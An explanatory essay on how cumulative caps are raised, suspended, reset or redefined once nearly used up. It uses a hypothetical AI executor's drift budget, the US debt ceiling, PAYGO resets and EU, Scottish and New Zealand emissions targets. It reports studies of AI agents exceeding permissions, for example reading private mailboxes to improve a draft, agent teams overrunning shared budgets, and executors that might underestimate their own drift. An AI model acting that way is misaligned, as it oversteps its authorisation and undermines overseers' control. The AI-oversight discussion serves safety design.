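# Raising or redefining cumulative limits once they are nearly exhausted

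## What a cap on an AI executor's total drift is

A cumulative cap limits the running total of something over many steps or a period of time. A per-step limit bounds each purchase or action but not their sum. The ceiling on United States federal debt is the most familiar cumulative cap. Governments also cap greenhouse gas emissions over a period of years, and companies that run online services cap the downtime they will tolerate in a month. The people in charge of such caps often raise, suspend or redefine them when the total comes close. Sometimes this corrects a mistake in the original number, and sometimes it means the cap never constrained anything.

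AI systems now carry out long tasks for people, and they can depart little by little from what those people approved. A cap on the total departure is a natural safeguard, but whether it protects anyone depends on what happens when the total reaches the cap. This will tend to happen late in the task, when most of the work is done and the benefit is still to come.

### Plans, critics and an executor

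Such a cap fits most easily into the "open agency" that Eric Drexler proposed while at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He contrasts it with a unitary agent, a single system that forms its own plans, possibly out of sight, and acts on them. In an open agency, generative models produce a range of proposals, most of which go unused, and other models criticise and compare them. In Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, people choose among the plans, with AI systems advising them on problems and trade-offs. Task-oriented systems then carry out the chosen plan in increments, under schedules and budgets, while independent monitors check the results and prompt revisions. People already build factories and develop drugs in roughly this way. The roles need not belong to separate machines, and Drexler notes that large models could in principle fill any or all of them.

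Suppose a company wants to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. One system drafts several plans, others look for faults in them, and a manager picks a plan of 40 steps. The executor is the AI system that carries out the approved plan step by step. The company is the principal, the person or body that the executor works for and that is harmed if the work goes wrong. At checkpoints, the executor pauses and a reviewer compares what it has done with the plan.

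Drexler argues that a system with an open-ended goal may have reason to gather power, since more power nearly always helps, whereas a bounded task with a deadline and a budget gives much less reason to do so. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Open Agency Model* objected that a designer could put the same limits on a unitary agent. That seems right, and a cap on drift could apply to a unitary agent too. But the open agency reliably supplies a plan that is written before the work starts and kept outside the system that executes it, and drift can't be measured without such a plan.

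### Drift

Drift is how far the executor's work, including its side effects, has departed in total from the approved plan. In the migration, the executor might merge two address fields that the plan kept apart, switch off a validation rule to get an awkward batch of records through, or change a setting in the neighbouring billing system because the import kept failing. There may be a decent reason for each change.

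Researchers use "drift" in narrower senses. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), "goal drift" occurs when a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall task, so the system takes actions that might be reasonable locally but contribute little to the result. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, by Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), studies systems that exceed their permissions with no attacker involved, because the extra access looks useful. In their example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email goes through private customer history and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. They ran 13 models on 648 tasks, each of which could be completed within bounds but offered a tempting shortcut outside them. The most capable models overstepped in 43 to 61 per cent of runs. Those rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, since every task contained a temptation by design,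 and the paper describes itself as a stress test. But 86 per cent of the tasks the team analysed had at least one run that succeeded without overstepping, which suggests that most of this drift was avoidable.

Cao and colleagues found that agents collected too much data mostly in the early and middle parts of a run, and widened the task or continued past its intended end mostly in the second half. An executor that followed this pattern would use up part of its drift allowance early, on information it did not need, and then reach the cap when it was also most inclined to go beyond the plan.

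### Why a limit on each step is not enough

Suppose the reviewer in the migration passes any step that departs from the plan by at most 5 units (what a unit might be comes later). The executor takes 40 steps and departs by 3 units on each. Every step passes and nobody has made a mistake, but the finished work is 120 units from the plan the manager approved.

Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 on one item and $250 in a day. It buys three items at $90 each, all within the limit for a single purchase, but the day's total is $270. They argue that a more accurate check on each purchase could not have helped, because only the total breaks a limit. The numbers are illustrative rather than taken from a deployed system, but the point is arithmetic and hardly needs field data. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in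 *Toward a Science of Intent*, state the general rule that a sequence of actions is authorised only if every action in it is authorised and the sequence as a whole meets a further constraint, which can cover cumulative risk, the order of steps and the like. For example, a company may let an employee draft payments and approve payments but forbid her to do both for the same payment.

A cumulative cap limits the executor's total departure while letting it depart more on the steps that need it. The company could also hold the total to 100 units over 40 steps by tightening the limit on each step to 2.5. But copying a table should need no departure, while the switch-over from the old system may need 10 units for good reasons, and a uniform limit of 2.5 would block it. If the plan grew to 50 steps, the total could also reach 125 units.

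Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, built a mechanism of this kind for a different quantity, the safety risk that an agent runs up over a workflow. Their system adds up the cost of the steps so far and subtracts it from a shared budget. Before the next action it samples several possible outcomes, gives the costliest ones the most weight, and checks whether the resulting figure fits within what remains. A risky step early on therefore narrows what the agent may do later. The same subtraction, with drift in place of risk, gives the quantity that matters most in what follows. If the cap is $C$ and the executor departs by $d_i$ units on step $i$, then after step $t$ the headroom is

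$$H_t = C - (d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_t),$$

the cap minus the total used so far.

A cap also needs someone or something to keep the count. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gave a team of three AI agents (a planner, an executor and a verifier) a shared limit of 20 command runs. The team exceeded the limit in all five trials, by a factor of about three. When it could see the live count, it still exceeded the limit in four of five trials. When the harness, the ordinary software around the models, kept the count and blocked the twenty-first run, the team stayed within the limit. Five trials per condition is weak evidence about the effect of showing the count, and the design almost guarantees the result with blocking. Still, the experiment distinguishes between telling an executor about a cap and enforcing it.

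### Who can change the cap

Even a harness that always stops the executor after 20 runs doesn't prevent a person from raising the limit to 30. The remaining terms concern the limit itself.

The budget holder is whoever has the authority to change the cap or let the executor exceed it. In the migration, this could be the manager who chose the plan, a separate risk officer, or, in a careless set-up, the executor itself. The budget holder can let work continue past the cap through an override or an amendment. An override lets the executor exceed the cap once. The cap doesn't change, and the next migration starts under the same limit. An amendment changes the cap or the rules for counting against it, for example by raising the limit from 100 to 120 or deciding that renamed fields no longer count as drift. Loosening is any change that lets the total go past the original cap: raising it, suspending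 it, resetting the count, redefining what counts, exempting some of the work, or rescheduling the date by which the cap applies.

A cap is credible if those who plan around it expect it to hold when they reach it. Strict enforcement does not guarantee this. If everybody involved knows that the manager will raise the cap on request, a sensible planner will treat the original number as a formality, even if the harness strictly enforces whatever number is set.

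### One unit of drift

All of this relies on the strong assumption that drift can be counted in one unit, that the units from different steps add up, and that the budget holder and everyone else agree on the count.

Work on side effects has long faced the same difficulties. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) reviewed methods that penalise an AI system for changing its surroundings. They separated three decisions for the designer, who must choose a baseline, a measure of deviation from it, and the weight of the penalty against the task. An approved plan helps with the baseline. Many of the methods compare the world with what it would have been had the system done nothing, which can reward a system for undoing its own task. In one example, a robot earns its reward by lifting a vase off a conveyor belt, then puts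 the vase back because it would have been on the belt anyway. If the baseline is the plan, putting the vase back is a further departure. Undoing an action can also be welcome, as when a robot that leaves the house to go shopping closes the front door behind it so that the wind does not knock a vase over. An executor that reverses one of its departures therefore has those units subtracted from its total here.

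Choosing a measure of deviation is harder, because there is no obvious way to weigh a merged field against an unauthorised look into a mailbox. Cao and colleagues report data, tools, scope and time separately. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), Orlanski, Roy and colleagues had coding agents extend their own programs over successive checkpoints. They tracked two kinds of decay and declined to merge them into one score because either can grow without the other. The first, the concentration of complexity in a few overgrown functions, rose in 77 per cent of runs. Instructions to write better code lowered the starting level but did not change the rate of decay. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows any scoring function and calibrates the strength of the penalty as the system runs. This gives guarantees on how often violations occur but leaves open which score to use.

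Adding up the departures at each step can overstate how far the final version is from the original. In an invented example from Kurady and colleagues, an insurance file is summarised three times, with departures of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.07 from one version to the next. These sum to 0.21, yet the last version is only 0.19 from the original. This gap is small, but it could be large if later departures cancelled earlier ones, and a budget holder near the limit would then have an argument for measuring from the original instead.

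### The migration at step 31

Under this assumption, suppose the company sets a cap of 100 units of drift on the whole migration. The completed migration is worth 450 to the company, in any currency. An incomplete one is worth nothing, since the business cannot run on two half-filled databases and would stay with the old one. Each unit of drift costs the company 3, in broken reports, repairs and confused staff, whether or not the migration finishes. Labour, meaning computing time and human reviewers' hours, costs 150 for all 40 steps. The executor has just finished step 31.

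| | Whole task | After step 31 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 40 | 31 | 9 |
| Drift, in units | cap of 100 | 92 | about 20 |
| Labour cost | 150 | 120 | 30 |

The executor has 8 units of headroom and needs about 20 for the remaining steps, so finishing as things stand would put it about 12 units over the cap. The company has four options.

It can stop. The cap holds, and the company has no migration.

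It can have the executor undo some of its departures, which restores headroom but takes extra work. How much headroom this restores depends on the departures, since the executor can turn a validation rule back on but can't recall a message that has reached customers. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) describes a system that goes back through an agent's actions, checks whether each has a reverse command, and hands over to a human operator where the agent cannot repair the damage.

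It can replan, sending the last nine steps back to the proposers and critics to look for a route that needs no more than 8 units. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) suggests that the executor is unlikely to find such a route unaided. In that test of long tool-using tasks, over 70 per cent of the failures of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were runs that strayed from every workable path and never got back, though newer models have since overtaken both. Replanning respects the cap only if the 92 units already used carry over. If the company approves a new plan and restarts the count from zero, it has in effect loosened the cap.

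The budget holder can instead loosen the cap and let the executor finish, either by overriding the cap for this migration or by amending the limit.

With nine steps to go and the whole 450 still to be earned, the last choice is obviously tempting. The manager could have predicted this when she set the cap, and so could anyone who drew up a plan to fit under it. The question is whether a cap of 100 can be credible under those conditions, and what the company would have to arrange before step 1 to make it credible while still allowing for cases in which 100 was the wrong number.

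## Raising, suspending and resetting: the US debt ceiling

The manager of the migration could allow the executor more drift without changing how drift is defined. She could raise the cap, suspend it or reset the count.

Raising a limit means increasing the cap while the count continues from its current total. If the cap goes from 100 to 120, an executor that has used 92 units has 28 left instead of 8.

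Suspending lifts the cap for a stated period. Units are still counted, but no total stops the work until the period ends. The effect then depends on the level at which the cap returns. Suppose the manager suspends it for steps 32 to 40 and the executor uses 20 more units, which takes the total to 112. If the cap returns at 100, the executor is 12 units over and has to correct the excess. If it returns at 112, the suspension has raised the cap by 12 units without anyone choosing that amount.

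Resetting keeps the cap and sets the count back to zero, so the executor has all 100 units again and the numbers look like those of a new project. Raising the cap to 192 would give the same headroom, but anyone could see that the company had allowed nearly twice the original drift.

The United States Congress has raised and suspended the ceiling on federal debt, and it has reset a separate count of the deficits that its new laws create.

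### The ceiling since 1917

The debt ceiling, or debt limit, is the legal maximum for total outstanding federal debt. It covers debt owed both to investors and to the government's own accounts, such as the Social Security trust funds.

The US debt ceiling began as a way to make borrowing easier. Before the First World War, Congress often authorised borrowing for one purpose at a time, such as building the Panama Canal, and set many of the terms itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's earlier history, *The Debt Limit*. The Second Liberty Bond Act of 1917 gave the Treasury more freedom in order to pay for the war. *Debt Ceiling Q&A*, by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which argues for lower deficits, puts the 1917 ceiling at $11.5 billion. Congress kept separate limits on different kinds of debt until 1939, when it placed nearly all debt under a single limit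 of $45 billion, about 10 per cent above the total at the time. Congress was replacing something like per-step limits with a cumulative cap to gain flexibility.

Congress has changed the debt limit 104 times since the end of the Second World War, including 22 times since 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Debt Limit* (2025). An older count of 78 still circulates. Fortune (2023) gave it as the total since 1917, which can't be right if the Congressional Research Service's count is correct.

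Frequent loosening is weak evidence of erosion on its own, though. The 104 changes include very short extensions. In 1990 Congress passed six temporary measures while it negotiated a budget agreement, and the Congressional Research Service's *Votes on Measures to Adjust the Statutory Debt Limit, 1978 to Present* (2023) shows that four of them changed only the ceiling's expiry date. The ceiling is also a fixed dollar amount, so even a thrifty Congress would have had to raise it now and then as prices and the economy grew. Roughly 40 of the changes seem to date from before 1978, yet federal debt fell from 118 per cent of national output in 1946 to 32 per cent in 1981. By the end of fiscal year 2025, however, the debt subject to the ceiling had climbed back to 125 per cent of output.

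Since 2013 Congress has also suspended the ceiling eight times. The table's dates and levels come from the Congressional Research Service's *Debt Limit Suspensions* (2025). The last column shows the rounded difference from the ceiling in force before each suspension.

| Suspension began | Ended | Ceiling on return, $ trillion | Rise, $ trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | May 2013 | 16.7 | 0.3 |
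| October 2013 | February 2014 | 17.2 | 0.5 |
| February 2014 | March 2015 | 18.1 | 0.9 |
| November 2015 | March 2017 | 19.8 | 1.7 |
| September 2017 | December 2017 | 20.5 | 0.6 |
| February 2018 | March 2019 | 22.0 | 1.5 |
| August 2019 | July 2021 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| June 2023 | January 2025 | 36.1 | 4.7 |

After each suspension, the ceiling was reset to cover whatever the Treasury had borrowed in the meantime. The suspensions account for $16.7 trillion, or about two-thirds, of the $24.7 trillion by which the ceiling has risen since the start of 2013, though none of the laws specified an amount. The largest rise came from the suspension of August 2019, which ran through the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic. It spared Congress a fight over the ceiling during an emergency, but nobody who voted for it could have known that it would allow another $6.4 trillion of debt.

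In July 2025 Congress returned to a stated dollar limit, raising the ceiling by $5 trillion to $41.1 trillion. The increase was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites an official estimate that the law also added $4.7 trillion to projected deficits over ten years.

Most of the new headroom is gone. The National Taxpayers Union put the remaining headroom at just under $1.4 trillion on 10 August 2026. UNN's *The U.S. national debt has reached a record $40.8 trillion* reports that the debt had reached that level by the start of December, which leaves about $0.3 trillion. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, expects the debt to reach the ceiling in February or March 2027, while the National Taxpayers Union projected May. President Trump wants Congress to raise the limit before the end of 2026, and Roll Call's *Cramer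 calls for debt limit action in lame-duck session* (2026) reports that at least one Republican senator wants his party to act while it still has a majority. Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to TASS's *US could reach debt limit by February 2027*, which cites The New York Times.

### Where the ceiling binds

A cap binds at the point where it stops something that would otherwise happen. For the debt ceiling, that point comes very late.

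Congress first passes laws that set spending and taxes, and the Treasury then borrows to cover any shortfall as bills fall due. When the debt reaches the ceiling, the Treasury keeps paying bills by spending its cash and using "extraordinary measures", which are accounting steps that temporarily hold down the debt that counts toward the ceiling. For example, it can stop investing some federal employees' retirement contributions in government securities and reimburse the fund later. Since 2013, the Treasury has relied on such measures for periods ranging from 5 to 231 days. The ceiling prevents payments only once the cash and the measures run out, on what is called the X-date.

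By then the decisions that created the debt are months or years old. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, makes this its central criticism. GAO's *Debt Limit* (2026) explains that the ceiling limits only the Treasury's power to finance what Congress has already decided, not how much the government spends. On the X-date the government already owes the pensions, the soldiers' pay and the interest on its bonds. If Congress refuses an increase, the Treasury still has a legal duty to pay them but no legal way to borrow the money.

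If Congress held to the ceiling once it binds, the government would default. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget quotes a 2023 estimate by Moody's Analytics that a default could shrink the economy by 4 per cent and eliminate nearly 6 million jobs. Such a default has never happened, so these figures deserve little weight, but hardly anyone disputes that it would harm the economy. Holding to the ceiling at that point would do more harm than the borrowing it was supposed to restrain. This is a case of time inconsistency, in which the choice that looked best beforehand is no longer the one people prefer when the time comes. GAO counts 13 impasses between 2011 and 2025 in which the debt reached the ceiling and Congress did not immediately loosen it. All 13 ended with a raise or a suspension.

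### Bargains and public votes

Defenders of the ceiling can accept all of this and still value it as an occasion for bargaining. Most of the major agreements to cut deficits since 1980 came with an increase in the ceiling. In the Budget Control Act of 2011, Congress allowed $2.1 trillion of further borrowing in stages and agreed to $917 billion of deficit reduction over ten years, mainly through caps on the spending it votes on each year. In 2023 it suspended the ceiling and capped the same kind of spending for two years.

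It is harder to say how much credit the ceiling deserves. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which thinks a debt-limit deadline can be a useful moment to take stock, concedes that while the deadline sometimes prompted a deal, at other times Congress was making one anyway and added the increase to it. Congress has also loosened earlier bargains. It raised the 2011 spending caps in the budget acts of 2015, 2018 and 2019, each of which also suspended the debt ceiling. In 2025 there was no bargain for restraint. Shai Akabas of the Bipartisan Policy Center told Fox Business, in *US debt tops $37 trillion* (2025), that neither party really regards the ceiling as an effective tool for restraint.

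The ceiling also forces members of Congress to vote in public for more debt. Some of these votes have been very close. In 2002, the House of Representatives passed an increase by 215 to 214. But Congress has found ways to avoid them. In some years, including 1980 and 2003, House rules treated an increase as passed once Congress had adopted its annual budget plan, so no member of the House had to vote on the debt by itself. A separate vote on the debt attracts attention largely because it comes after the more important decisions about spending and taxes. Avoiding that vote weakens the ceiling as a public test, but it also brings the decision about debt closer to those earlier decisions, as GAO has been asking.

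These benefits have to be weighed against the costs of each impasse. People often quote $1.3 billion for 2011, which was GAO's 2012 estimate of the extra borrowing costs in that fiscal year. GAO now estimates $26 million or $27 million for 2011, depending on how it measures investors' concern, and a total of $107 million to $161 million in 2024 dollars for the eight impasses it modelled between 2011 and 2023. GAO warns against comparing the old and new estimates directly, but it also says that the newer method lets it attribute costs to the impasses with more confidence. The $1.3 billion figure should probably no longer be used.

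The new estimate covers only the first year's interest on securities sold while investors were worried. It leaves out lasting damage to confidence and the time banks and officials spend preparing for a default. Even so, $161 million over a dozen years is tiny for a government that now pays about $1.1 trillion a year in interest. The serious objection to the ceiling is that Congress keeps approaching a default over a cap it does not intend to keep.

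### Resetting the pay-as-you-go scorecard

If the problem with the debt ceiling is that deficits count against it too late, an obvious remedy is to count them when Congress passes the laws that cause them. Congress created such a count in the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, part of a law that also raised the debt ceiling by $1.9 trillion.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) keeps two running totals, or scorecards, of what new laws on taxes and mandatory spending are expected to add to deficits. One averages the effect over five years and the other over ten. If Congress passes laws in one session that add $10 billion to deficits over five years and $40 billion over ten, OMB enters $2 billion a year on the first scorecard and $4 billion a year on the second. Savings count as credits. If either scorecard shows a net cost for the coming budget year when the session ends,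 the president must order automatic cuts across non-exempt mandatory programmes to offset that cost. The cap on net costs is therefore zero, and it applies to commitments before the Treasury borrows to meet them.

No president has ever ordered the cuts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026), Congress avoided them by excluding laws from the ten-year scorecard, which kept $10.2 trillion off it, and by resetting the balance to zero, which removed a net $6.8 trillion more.

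Congress has reset the PAYGO scorecard five times. The 2018 reset reduced headroom by erasing a $55 billion credit on the ten-year scorecard. The later resets all loosened the limit, and the amounts grew quickly: $7.7 billion in 2019, $39.9 billion in 2020, $2.4 trillion in 2024 and $4.4 trillion in 2025. Part of the 2024 balance came from the American Rescue Plan, the pandemic relief law of 2021. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard* records that Congress let that law onto the scorecard, then postponed the balance before wiping it.

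After the tax cuts of summer 2025, the five-year scorecard showed a cost of about $529 billion a year, and the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act required matching cuts. Avoiding those cuts took 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. According to the Washington Examiner's *Congress used government funding bill to 'erase' $3.4 trillion in deficits*, Congress put the 2025 reset into a government funding bill because that bill needed 60 votes anyway. The reset was a single clause providing that the balances "shall be zero". The June 2026 scorecard, in OMB's *Statutory Estimates of Pay-As-You-Go Legislation* (2026), accordingly shows zeros for balances from earlier sessions. A reader who saw only that line would conclude that Congress had paid for everything, but OMB explains in the Federal Register (2026) that a law set the balances to zero.

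The scorecard counts a cost at the right moment, when a law passes, but that was not enough because nothing in the Act stops the law from passing. The penalty comes at the end of the session and falls on programmes that may be unrelated to the new cost. Congress then faces a choice much like the one on the X-date. It can accept a painful cut or pass a line of text that makes the cut unnecessary.

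### Counting drift when the executor commits to it

The harness should therefore count an executor's drift when the executor commits to a step, and should be able to block the step then.

Suppose that at step 10 of the migration the executor proposes to give every customer a new reference number, because some of the old ones clash. The change itself adds 3 units of drift, and adapting the invoices and reports, which still use the old numbers, will add another 15 in steps 33 to 38. If the company counts drift only as it occurs, the reviewer at step 10 sees 3 units and approves the change. After step 31 the count is 92, and 15 of the 20 units still to come are for adapting the invoices and reports. Refusing that work now would be the company's equivalent of default, because it would leave customers with numbers that the billing system can't read.

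If the harness counts at commitment, the reviewer sees 18 units at step 10. She can ask whether it would be better to keep the old numbers and repair only the ones that clash, while that is still cheap. If she approves the change anyway, the harness sets aside 15 units for its consequences. Headroom then becomes

$$H_t = C - (d_1 + \dots + d_t) - R_t,$$

where $R_t$ is the drift that the executor has already made unavoidable but that has not yet happened. As the consequences arrive, their units move from $R_t$ into the ordinary count, so nothing counts twice.

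After step 31, this formula gives $100 - 92 - 15 = -7$, where the simple count gave 8. The harness would have blocked further drift earlier, when 85 units had arrived and 15 were set aside. That would have stopped only new departures. The executor could still have finished adapting the invoices, because the cap already had room for them. GAO wants Congress to decide on debt together with spending and taxes for the same reason, and the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget lists limits on future obligations among the possible replacements for the ceiling.

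Counting at commitment depends on forecasts, which can be wrong. Roll Call (2026) reports that federal revenue fell below expectations in 2026 after the Supreme Court ruled against many of the president's tariffs. Estimates made when Congress passed its spending laws would not have included that shortfall. The harness should therefore correct $R_t$ as actual figures arrive. An executor trained to finish its tasks may also make its estimates too low, so a separate system should make them.

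Counting earlier lets the company discover the shortage while it has cheaper ways to deal with it, but does not make the migration fit under its cap. A manager who can reset the count can still erase the shortage as easily as Congress did.

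## Redefining, exempting and rescheduling: relaxed emissions targets

A budget holder can also loosen a cap without changing its headline number, by changing the rules for counting against it. Redefining means measuring the total differently. Exempting means leaving part of the total out of the count. Rescheduling means changing the period over which the count runs, or the date by which the total must be under the cap. In the migration, the manager could do any of these and still truthfully report that the cap had been 100 units throughout.

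Emissions targets offer good examples because they run for decades and governments publish their counting rules in detail. Since 2024, the European Union, Scotland and New Zealand have relaxed climate targets.

### Limits on a total and limits on a yearly rate

Many emissions targets limit emissions in a single year rather than their cumulative total. Until 2024, for example, Scotland had a target of "75 per cent below 1990 levels by 2030". On its own, such a target allows a country to meet it after ten years of high emissions or ten years of low ones. These two paths cause different amounts of warming, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and the warming depends on the total that people have emitted.

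The difference matters most after a year of high emissions. A country that exceeds a yearly limit doesn't have to make up the excess later, but it does if the limit is on total emissions. Replacing yearly limits with a total can therefore be quite strict, as long as the total is no larger than the sum of the yearly limits.

The EU's standard for new cars also limits a rate, the average grams of carbon dioxide emitted per kilometre by the cars that a manufacturer registers in a year. If a manufacturer sells twice as many cars, their total emissions can double without changing the average.

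### Averaging over three years

In 2025 the EU changed the period over which carmakers have to meet this standard. Until then, a manufacturer whose average exceeded its target in any year owed a penalty. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lets it average its results over 2025 to 2027 instead, and keeps the targets themselves. If $n_y$ is the number of cars it registers in year $y$, $e_y$ their average emissions and $T_y$ the target, the old rule was $e_y \le T_y$ in every year. The new one is

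$$\sum_y n_y e_y \le \sum_y n_y T_y,$$

with both sums running over the three years. This is a small cumulative cap, because an excess in one year now carries over into the next.

Suppose the target is 93.6 grams each year and a carmaker registers the same number of cars every year. Its cars average 100 grams in 2025 and 95 in 2026, which is 6.4 and 1.4 over the target. To make up the combined 7.8 grams, its 2027 cars must average 85.8. The three-year average is then 93.6, and the total is no higher than if the carmaker had met the target every year. But if the 2027 cars only just meet the yearly target, the three-year average is 96.2 and the carmaker has failed. If its sales halve in 2027, that year's cars must average 78, because the three-year average is weighted by registrations.

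So averaging does not have to loosen the total limit, provided that carmakers make the cuts needed in the final year and the EU still requires them to.

The change came early in the period. The Commission, which proposes EU laws, had put it forward by the start of April 2025, and the Parliament approved it in May by 458 votes to 101. The European Parliament's *CO2 emissions* defends it as support for an industry facing rapid technological change and stronger competition, and says that manufacturers could offset an excess by beating the target later. Transport & Environment, a green lobby group, said this must be the final concession, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *EU gives European carmakers more time to comply with CO2 standards* (2025). The regulation's preamble also describes a "one-off flexibility", but seven months later the Commission proposed the same averaging for 2030 to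 2032.

### Counting the same cars differently

The EU may also make its emissions targets easier to meet in 2027 through the way it calculates official emissions for plug-in hybrids, which have both a battery and a combustion engine. The calculation depends on the utility factor, the share of a car's distance that regulators assume it covers on the battery. If a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery, a utility factor of 0.8 gives it an official figure of 30 grams, while a factor of 0.5 gives the same car, driven the same way, a figure of 75.

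Regulators were due to lower the factor on 29 November 2026. The day before, the Commission proposed keeping the old one until 2030, as Potter reports in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*. The Commission's reasons were continuity and less paperwork for carmakers. Keeping a measure unchanged during a compliance period has some merit, but the freeze would hold down the official emissions figures for the models concerned in the same year that carmakers are supposed to make up for their earlier excess.

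Credits work in a similar way. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would count each small electric car made in the EU as 1.3 cars until 2034, and the Parliament's Environment Committee wants 1.4. Suppose a carmaker sells 10 of these cars, which emit nothing, and 90 others that each emit 104 grams of CO2 per kilometre. Its average is 93.6 grams. With a multiplier of 1.4, the carmaker divides the same emissions by 104 cars instead of 100, and its official average drops to 90. The multiplier may well encourage companies to build small electric cars, but it also lets them sell dirtier cars.

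### The 2035 target

The same proposal would relax the EU's 2035 emissions target for new cars. Current law requires their average emissions to be 100 per cent below the 2021 target from 2035, which in practice ends the sale of new petrol and diesel cars. The Commission proposed 90 per cent, with credits for low-carbon steel and renewable fuels making up the rest. The Brussels Times reports in *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* that the Environment Committee voted by 48 to 30 for a lower figure in November 2026.

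| | Current law | Commission, December 2025 | Environment Committee, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut for new cars from 2035 | 100% | 90% | 87.5% |
| Further cut through credits | none | up to 10% (steel 7%, fuels 3%) | up to 7.5% (steel) |
| Emissions with no offsetting cut | none | none | 5% |
| Cut for new vans from 2035 | 100% | 90% | 80% |

The Commission's text sets the target at 90 per cent, yet its explanatory memorandum describes the preferred option as "maintaining the 2035 100% reduction targets". Both descriptions are defensible if the credits represent real cuts, because avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide in a steelworks benefits the climate as much as avoiding a tonne on the road. But if the steelworks would have cut its emissions anyway, the credit represents no additional cut, and some of the carmaker's emissions are just left out of the count.

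The committee would go further and exempt 5 per cent. It would also redefine "zero-emission vehicle" to include combustion cars that run only on eligible renewable or low-carbon fuels, although these cars still emit carbon dioxide from their exhaust pipes. Massimiliano Salini, the Italian member in charge of the file, says the present definition has a "flaw" because it considers only tailpipe emissions, according to Argus Media's *EU committee mulls revised CO2 targets for cars, vans* (2026). He has a point, since plants take carbon dioxide out of the air before they are made into fuel. But the argument would be equally valid if carmakers were well ahead of the target, and it would be more persuasive if its supporters were not also asking for a weaker target.

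The Commission cites a "risk of non-compliance" and serious competition, but doesn't claim that carmakers are about to break a limit that applies in nine years. In its public consultation, most of industry called the 2035 target unattainable because drivers were taking up electric cars more slowly than expected, while environmental groups, academics, electricity companies and some member states wanted stable rules. *Joint Letter on the Revision of the CO₂ Emission Standards* (2026), which Transport & Environment published through CleanTechnica, objects that counting combustion vehicles as clean would make the signal to the market less clear. Primary Ignition's *MEPs on Environment Committee vote 48 to 30* (2026) reports that the European carmakers' association thinks the committee's changes for cars are "too limited in scope and duration". It also reports Transport & Environment's projection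 that carmakers could comply in 2035 even if half their sales were electric cars with a combustion engine to extend their range.

None of this is law yet. The full Parliament is due to vote on its position in December 2026, and must then negotiate with the member states' governments. In late November the governments were still discussing a compromise, as ANSA reports in *Sul tavolo dei Paesi Ue più flessibilità su target auto 2030*. That draft keeps the 90 per cent figure for now. It would let carmakers that beat their target in 2029 save up to 7 grams of credit for 2030 and 2031. This is averaging in the opposite order, with the good year first, which is much better for the cap's credibility because nobody has to trust a promise about a later year.

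### Scotland's five-year budgets

Scotland's targets looked the strictest of the three. A 2019 law required net zero emissions by 2045. It also set annual targets and three interim ones, starting with a cut of 56 per cent for 2020 and rising to 75 per cent for 2030 and 90 per cent for 2040. Scotland had already missed some of these targets. The political magazine Holyrood reports that officials blamed one miss on the return of domestic travel after the Covid lockdown.

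In March 2024 the Climate Change Committee, which advises the Scottish and UK governments, judged Scotland's 2030 target to be "beyond what is credible", as quoted by the law firm Burness Paull. The committee doubted that supply chains and investment could grow fast enough. The Scottish Government introduced a bill in September, and the Scottish Parliament's *Climate Change (Emissions Reduction Targets) (Scotland) Act 2024* (2024) became law on 22 November. It abolished the annual and interim targets but kept the date for net zero. Ministers must now set carbon budgets that limit total emissions in each five-year period from 2026 to 2045.

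The Law Society of Scotland's *Climate change bill passed* (2024) gives the main argument for the change, that events such as unusually cold weather can push a single year over its target. The Climate Change Committee had also recommended budgets, which fit the physics better than single-year targets, for the reason given above. The defenders therefore seem to be right about the form of the new limits.

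Replacing annual limits with a five-year budget can leave total permitted emissions unchanged or raise them. Suppose the old annual limits for five years were 50, 48, 46, 44 and 42 units, which add up to 230. A five-year budget of 230 would keep the total the same and let ministers offset higher emissions from a cold winter in other years. A budget of 260 would raise the total by 30 units, but the public could see this only if somebody added up the old limits and compared them with the budget. The Scottish Parliament voted to abolish the old limits before ministers had set the first budget, so its members had no new number to compare.

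The change also delays any judgement that the government has failed. Progress against the annual targets was assessed every year, but the first budget runs to 2030. Unless emissions use it up early, nobody will know for certain whether Scotland has kept to it until the figures for that year are in. The Act also postponed the government's next climate plan. According to a Scottish Parliament briefing on the bill, the old law required ministers to produce the plan by March 2025, while the new one requires it "as soon as practicable" after the first budget takes effect.

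### New Zealand's methane target

New Zealand's target of net zero by 2050 excludes biogenic methane, which comes mostly from livestock and rotting waste and has its own target. In 2019, with support from both government and opposition, the country set that target at 24 to 47 per cent below 2017 levels by 2050. In October 2025 the government announced a range of 14 to 24 per cent, and the New Zealand Parliament's *Climate Change Response (2050 Target and Other Matters) Amendment Act 2025* (2025) put it into law in December. The old minimum cut of 24 per cent is now the top of the range, and the most methane the law allows in 2050 has risen from 76 to 86 per cent of 2017 emissions.

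The government lowered its methane target openly. Because methane had a separate target, the government could do this and still keep its headline target of net zero by 2050, which covers only long-lived gases. An exemption can therefore make it easier to loosen limits later, because fewer people know about the limit on the exempted part.

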